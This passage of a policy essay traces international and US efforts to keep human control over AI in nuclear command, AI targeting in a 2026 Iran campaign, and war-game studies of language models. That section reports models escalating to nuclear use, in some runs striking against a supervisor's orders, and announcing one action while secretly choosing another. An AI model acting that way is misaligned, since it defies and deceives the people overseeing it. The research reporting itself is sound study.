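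The November text also dropped a reference to "appropriate levels of human judgment". It added that militaries should train people who use AI, or approve its use, to "mitigate the risk of automation bias", which is closer to Klare's 2020 concern. The Declaration covers military AI in general, so the training should cover software that nuclear staffs rely on. It may well help an officer who works with a system every day, but it is less likely to reach a president who sees the output for the first time during a crisis.

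### Seoul and Lima

The clause returned at the second REAIM summit, held in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. Sixty-one states supported the summit's outcome document, the "Blueprint for Action", according to *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The text, in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), repeats the deleted words almost exactly, but adds that they are "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". This addition is consistent with the guess about why the clause had been removed. The blueprint also lists decision-support systems for combat among the uses of AI that deserve particular attention.

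About 30 of the governments represented in Seoul did not support the blueprint. China was one of them, although it had endorsed the call to action in The Hague, as Lee reported in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*. The Japan Times also named Russia and Israel as non-supporters. Klare and Liang noted that China's foreign ministry gave no reason for its decision, and found the refusals striking because the blueprint was non-binding and its proposals were fairly unrestrictive.

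Despite its refusal, China joined the United States in affirming the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The official Chinese summary included the same point, according to Asia Financial. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, White House, 2024).

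The Lima wording is narrower than the Seoul clause. In Seoul, governments called for human involvement in the actions that inform a nuclear decision, which would include warning and analysis. Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision. A government could let software interpret its radar data, rank its options and recommend a strike, and still keep the Lima promise as long as a person gave the order.

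The two leaders also did not define human control or provide any way to check it. The agreements in Klare's plan start with political promises of this kind, so the statement is a small step along the route he proposed. He had suggested a different first agreement, a pledge against cyberattacks on NC3. Shanahan describes the wider international consensus as an agreement "in principle rather than in practice".

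### The launch bill

Some members of Congress wanted a rule with legal force. On 26 April 2023 Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act with fellow Democrat Don Beyer and Republican Ken Buck. Senator Edward Markey introduced a companion bill on 1 May with Jeff Merkley, Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren. US policy already required a human in the loop, but the sponsors said in a press release, reprinted by the Framingham Source, that they wanted to protect nuclear command from "any future change in policy".

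The bill would work through money. Under the text of the U.S. Senate's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023), the government could not spend federal funds on using an autonomous weapons system to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch, unless the system was under "meaningful human control". The bill takes its definition of an autonomous weapons system from the Pentagon. Meaningful human control means human control of two things:

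- the selection and engagement of targets
- the time, location and manner of use

This is unusually concrete, given how long diplomats in Geneva had argued over the degree of human oversight to require.

Klare and Rostampour (2023), in *ChatGPT Sparks U.S. Debate Over Military Use of AI*, reported the bill without endorsing it. They quoted Lieu's view that AI "can never be a substitute for human judgment" in launching nuclear weapons, and said some analysts feared that modernizing NC3 would dilute human control. They also wrote that this modernization involved "widespread integration of advanced AI systems". That is a stronger claim than Klare made in 2020, and it fits poorly with Shanahan's later finding that no nuclear state appeared to intend direct integration.

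The House bill gained 25 co-sponsors, five of them Republicans, but the American Institute of Physics (AIP) bill tracker (2023) lists no action after its introduction, and the bill is now defunct. Lieu also tried to attach the idea to larger bills. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–10* (2023), offered to the annual defense policy bill, would have required the secretary of defense to ensure meaningful human control over the launch of any nuclear weapon. In September he offered a one-sentence funding ban, the *Amendment to H.R. 4365, as Reported* (2023), which left "meaningful human control" undefined. Fox News reported that Markey filed a Senate amendment based on the original bill.

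Congress did later put a softer principle into law. Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents) makes it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's nuclear orders. The section does not ban any spending. Congress also used it to welcome AI as a way to strengthen early-warning networks, where Klare thinks a mistake could be most dangerous.

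### Would a ban answer the worry about advice?

The bill would have stopped the most extreme proposals. It would almost certainly have forbidden the automated "dead hand" that Lowther and McGiffin suggested, because a machine would have controlled when nuclear weapons were used.

Klare's 2020 argument was about software that informs the decision to launch. Suppose a program combines satellite and radar data, reports incoming missiles and offers the president three responses. It is probably not an autonomous weapons system under the Pentagon's definition, because it cannot engage a target without further human action. If the president chooses the target and the time, the government has complied with the law even if the warning was false. Lieu's June amendment might have covered slightly more, because it was not limited to autonomous weapons and required human control of target selection. But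 a president who picks from a software-generated list of targets could still be said to control the selection.

The policy of keeping a human in the loop is broader as written, since it covers actions critical to "informing" a president's decision as well as executing it. Liang (2024), in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, reports that in October 2024 the Biden administration prohibited agencies from using AI to remove that human, and allowed no waivers. But the phrase "human in the loop" sets no standard for what the human must know or do, so an officer who glances at a screen and passes on its conclusion counts as being in the loop.

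*Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), by Klare and Liang, describes other gaps. The Arms Control Association published it four days before the Lima meeting. Because Klare is a co-author, the paper develops his argument rather than testing it independently. Its best point concerns decisions that nobody regards as nuclear. Early in a war between two nuclear powers, planners might ask a program to propose conventional targets. Human staff would normally check whether a strike could threaten the enemy's nuclear forces, but a program with poor code or incomplete data might give that danger too little weight. A commander could then approve a strike that hits an NC3 facility. Humans would have made every formal decision, and the rule about nuclear decisions would not have applied because the strike was treated as conventional.

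They also describe how drones that can find mobile missile launchers might frighten a country into keeping more warheads ready to launch on warning. This could also happen with a human still in the loop. Developers who lack real data might train warning software on thousands of simulated surprise attacks, and the software could then mistake a conventional strike for the start of a nuclear one.

Shanahan's support for this view counts for more because he is wary of arms control for AI. He adds that the software need not be near a nuclear command post. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many ordinary military networks feed or could feed into them. An analyst might use a language model to prepare a routine assessment, which colleagues then include in a broader one that reaches nuclear planners. By then, nobody may know that AI shaped it. If several systems depend on one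 another, a small early error can become a large one by the time it reaches the president.

For this reason Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Klare and Liang would separate early-warning systems from the systems that authorize nuclear use, and require a person to carry information from one to the other. That would stop a false alarm from passing automatically into the launch system. But the person might still believe the alarm, and the extra step takes time that a president may not have. Time may also limit the value of disclosure, since Shanahan warns that in a real crisis there may be none to question what AI contributed. Both measures would still do more to guard against bad advice than a ban on launch by machines, and Congress could require them without waiting for Russia or China.

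## UN votes, the Iran war and new bills, 2025 and 2026

In 2023 and 2024 the United States led the effort to write voluntary rules for military AI. Under President Trump, it began to oppose even UN talks on the subject. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology assistant, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*).

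### Two votes at the UN

That autumn the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and security, approved two resolutions on military AI. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, called them pioneering, and noted that one was the Assembly's first attempt to address AI in nuclear command systems (NC3). (He dates both committee votes to 6 November, but NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025) had reported the NC3 vote by 1 November.)

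The broader resolution urges states to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI, and provides for three days of talks in 2026. It passed the committee by 166 to 5, with five abstentions. On 1 December the full Assembly adopted it as Resolution 80/58 by 167 to 5, again with five abstentions (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026). Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted no.

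The NC3 resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), had less support. The committee approved it by 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions, and the Assembly adopted it as Resolution 80/23 by 118 to 9, also with 44 abstentions. In the resolution, member states demand human control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI, until nuclear weapons are totally eliminated. They also urge nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

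The resolution's preamble is close to Klare's argument, citing distorted decision-making, shorter response times and automation bias. The demand for oversight covers the whole command system, so it goes further than the promise Biden and Xi made in Lima, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and the text does not define oversight.

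The United States had voted for a similar resolution on military AI in 2024. In its *Explanation of vote*, the US delegation now warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over a critical technology and American warfighters. It said UN attempts to determine the future of AI would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation, though it welcomed discussions outside the UN. Klare linked this position to Trump's call for American dominance in AI and to technology executives' complaints about regulation.

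The delegation's statement covers only the broader resolution. Klare inferred, plausibly, that the American vote against the NC3 text was consistent with the same outlook.

Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the NC3 resolution: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Britain and France did so even though the resolution cites their own promise of human control. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, attributes the opposition to fear of future commitments that could constrain nuclear strategy. That explains the British and French votes better than an objection to human control would.

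### A Coruña and Geneva

Talks outside the UN did not go much better. At the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the final declaration. The United States and China declined to sign, Pandey (2026) reported in *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*. Signatories included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine.

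The declaration was non-binding, like the blueprint that about 60 countries had supported in Seoul. Its 20 principles were more concrete, which made some governments uncomfortable, according to Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process. Delegates also mentioned strained relations between Washington and its European allies. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not.

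The talks required by Resolution 80/58 took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June. Klare (2026) reported in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the United States did not attend. Most of the discussion concerned conventional war, although some participants warned about AI in nuclear command. Participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges, which Klare had proposed in 2020. Russia rejected any binding measure, and the only consensus was that further talks would be useful.

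### AI targeting in Iran

The United States began an air and missile campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026, and American officials said that the AI-powered Maven Smart System helped choose the targets. Klare (2026) describes how the system works in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It identifies possible targets, picks the unit best placed to strike each one, and proposes a route and munitions. A commander can then choose a target and a strike package by clicking on a screen. After an attack, it can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

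Maven is a decision-support system of the kind Klare had warned about, though it is used for conventional weapons. Human officers supposedly review every target, but the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British think tank, feared that approval could become "a mere formality" because people would rely on the machine's output.

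The pace makes hurried review likely but doesn't prove it, because the figures don't include how long an officer spent on each target or how often anyone rejected a recommendation.

The war's worst known error doesn't clearly support the case against AI either. On the first day, a US cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The school had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school. In describing a preliminary military assessment, Klare also mentions an AI-generated target list and inadequate human supervision. But he calls AI's role unclear, and cites officials who told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed "human error in wartime".

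The two explanations are compatible. A program that relies on an outdated map will repeat the map's mistakes, and a reviewer who checks the target against the same map will approve it. To catch the mistake, someone would have to look at recent images or ask a local expert, which takes time.

Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the campaign was not a direct test of Klare's main fear, but its targets included more than 2,000 command-and-control sites and 1,500 air defense sites. In a war with China or Russia, a reviewer would have to determine whether such a site also served nuclear forces.

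### Oversight of every step

Klare published his broadest demand for human control in The Nation three weeks into the war. *AI Goes to War* (Klare, 2026) discusses a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its Claude model for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. During the negotiations, Emil Michael, the undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, also asked about using Claude to help shoot down missiles in a nuclear war. Klare found this brief exchange the most concerning.

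He expected AI to calculate the paths of incoming missiles, guide interceptors and generate possible American responses. It might misjudge an attack or propose excessive retaliation. He concluded that humans must "retain oversight over every step in the nuclear decision-making process".

In April 2020 Klare had asked only that humans keep ultimate control over the use of nuclear weapons. The new demand closes the gap in that position by covering the warning and the list of options as well as the final order. It is also much harder to meet, because someone would have to check a satellite warning, the assessment based on it and the proposed responses before the missiles arrived, and Klare did not explain how this could be done. He also wrote, citing unclassified sources without naming them, that AI "is being integrated into every aspect of NC3". That claim goes well beyond what Shanahan had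 found a year earlier.

### What language models do in war games

To support his demand, Klare wrote that Claude, ChatGPT and Meta's Llama had all favored escalation when tested in war games, "including the precipitous use of nuclear weapons". He didn't name a study, but the most likely source is 2024 work by Rivera and colleagues, perhaps together with a 2025 follow-up. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarizes both. Rivera and colleagues had language models run fictional countries that could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All the models escalated at first, but peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and nuclear strikes were rare. The follow-up tested 12 newer models, including versions of all three that Klare named, and found similar results. Some of these newer models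 launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

Klare was right about the general tendency, but his wording makes nuclear use sound more typical than it was. The results of newer experiments are more complicated.

The most alarming results came from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one.

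Every game included nuclear threats or displays by at least one side. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini deliberately chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule escalated its already extreme moves. No model chose any of the eight options to make concessions, even when it was losing.

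GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 percent of its games without a time limit and in all of its games with one. This result matters to Klare's argument, which is largely about what leaders do when time runs out, but the model was playing a leader, not advising a human one. Payne also cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the story.

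*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much more restraint. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They asked eight models to recommend an action from a fixed list. They varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

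In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, and Claude never did. Threats appeared in 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model. GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments, so the choice of models cannot fully explain the difference between their results. In one experiment, models gave a single recommendation, while in the other they faced an opponent that also escalated as a crisis built over many turns.

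Jensen and colleagues also found that the models' advice was inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. Models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10 percent when advising the United States, though real differences in policy may explain some of that gap.

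In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine language models the same fictional crisis, with the same nine rounds of history, in different languages. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Touchent presented the crisis as an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch.

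None of these experiments tested a system that a military had configured for nuclear staff, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used. Most also did not compare the models with people. Lamparth and colleagues did so in a US-China war game without nuclear options, and found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts. For a president, the models' instability may be as serious a problem as their aggression, because staff who run the program once see one confident recommendation and cannot tell that a second run might have produced a different one.

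### The Gillibrand and Slotkin bills

Two Democratic US senators proposed limits on military AI in 2026. Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March, and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act on 2 June. Defense One (2026) reported that Gillibrand's bill had no co-sponsors and that she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the annual defense policy bill.

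Both bills would restrict autonomous weapons, domestic surveillance and the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons. Slotkin's bill would let the secretary of defense waive the limits on autonomous weapons in "extraordinary circumstances" affecting national security, while Gillibrand's would require a joint resolution of Congress before the secretary could field fully autonomous weapons.

Gillibrand's bill also comes closer to addressing Klare's concern about AI advice. It creates a category of "high-consequence" AI that includes nuclear command and control and support for lethal targeting. According to Gillibrand's office, an undersecretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve each such system in writing before the military used it. The requirement would cover software that only makes recommendations, but it would not ban such software.

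In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of*, Klare called Gillibrand's bill ambitious. He described the exceptions in both bills as "very strict", because senior officials would have to give a credible explanation for using them. But he conceded that a determined Pentagon "will always find a way to get around Congress".

Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University who studies military technology, was more critical. He pointed out that Emil Michael, a strong advocate of military AI, would be one of the officials able to approve high-consequence systems. He also objected that Slotkin's bill requires "appropriate" human judgment without defining the term, and asked what penalties violators would face.

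González has the better argument on approval by officials, because their approval is a weak check when they want the system themselves. His objection is weaker against Gillibrand's rule on autonomous weapons, since Congress would have to vote. Neither bill would require Congress to vote on nuclear decision support.

### What entered the defense bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal year 2027 defense bill on 10 June. Its AI provisions largely follow a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, rather than Slotkin's or Gillibrand's, and the Republican majority accepted them into the text (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Arms Control Association, 2026).

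The draft would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", but it leaves out Gillibrand's ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons. For autonomous weapons and military AI, it keeps the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but makes it more specific. Operators must be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. These records would help investigators after an event like the Minab strike, and might eventually show how carefully people review the software's recommendations.

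The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. Its testing rules would depend on an office whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds.

None of this had become law by late October. The House passed its version of the defense bill by 216 to 212 in July, according to *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House version with the Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to include strong limits in the final act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

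### The association's proposals and the Geneva decision

In September, Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, set out a wider program in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). He called the principle of a human in the loop necessary but insufficient. He wanted the major nuclear powers to commit formally to human control over nuclear use, ideally in a binding agreement, and to hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. These firebreaks are much like the tripwires Klare had cited in 2023.

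Kimball also proposed that military officials report regularly on the AI tools used in nuclear operations, with independent audits. The audits would go beyond Klare's exchange of protocols, which nobody outside a military could easily check. But the auditors would need access to some of a government's most secret systems, and Kimball did not say who they would be.

Kimball's most useful addition may be his call for nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This has little to do with software, but it would ease the time pressure and make the oversight Klare wants at every step more realistic. Kimball acknowledged that the Trump administration had not engaged constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons.

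Diplomats made more progress on autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft a text (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). The governments did not decide whether the rules would be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

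In 2023, Klare foresaw a stalemate and feared it would help weapons developers. The stalemate lasted more than three years, while militaries continued to develop and use autonomous weapons. Pakistan's defense minister told the Security Council that the country's May 2025 conflict with India was the first in which one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous weapons against another.

Klare had also thought that supporters of a treaty might turn to the General Assembly, which they have done only in part. In May 2025, 96 states joined two days of consultations at the Assembly, but Bruun and colleagues report that most still preferred to work through Geneva. Because the Geneva talks operate by consensus, Russia or the United States can still block a binding text when the experts' two years end in late 2028.
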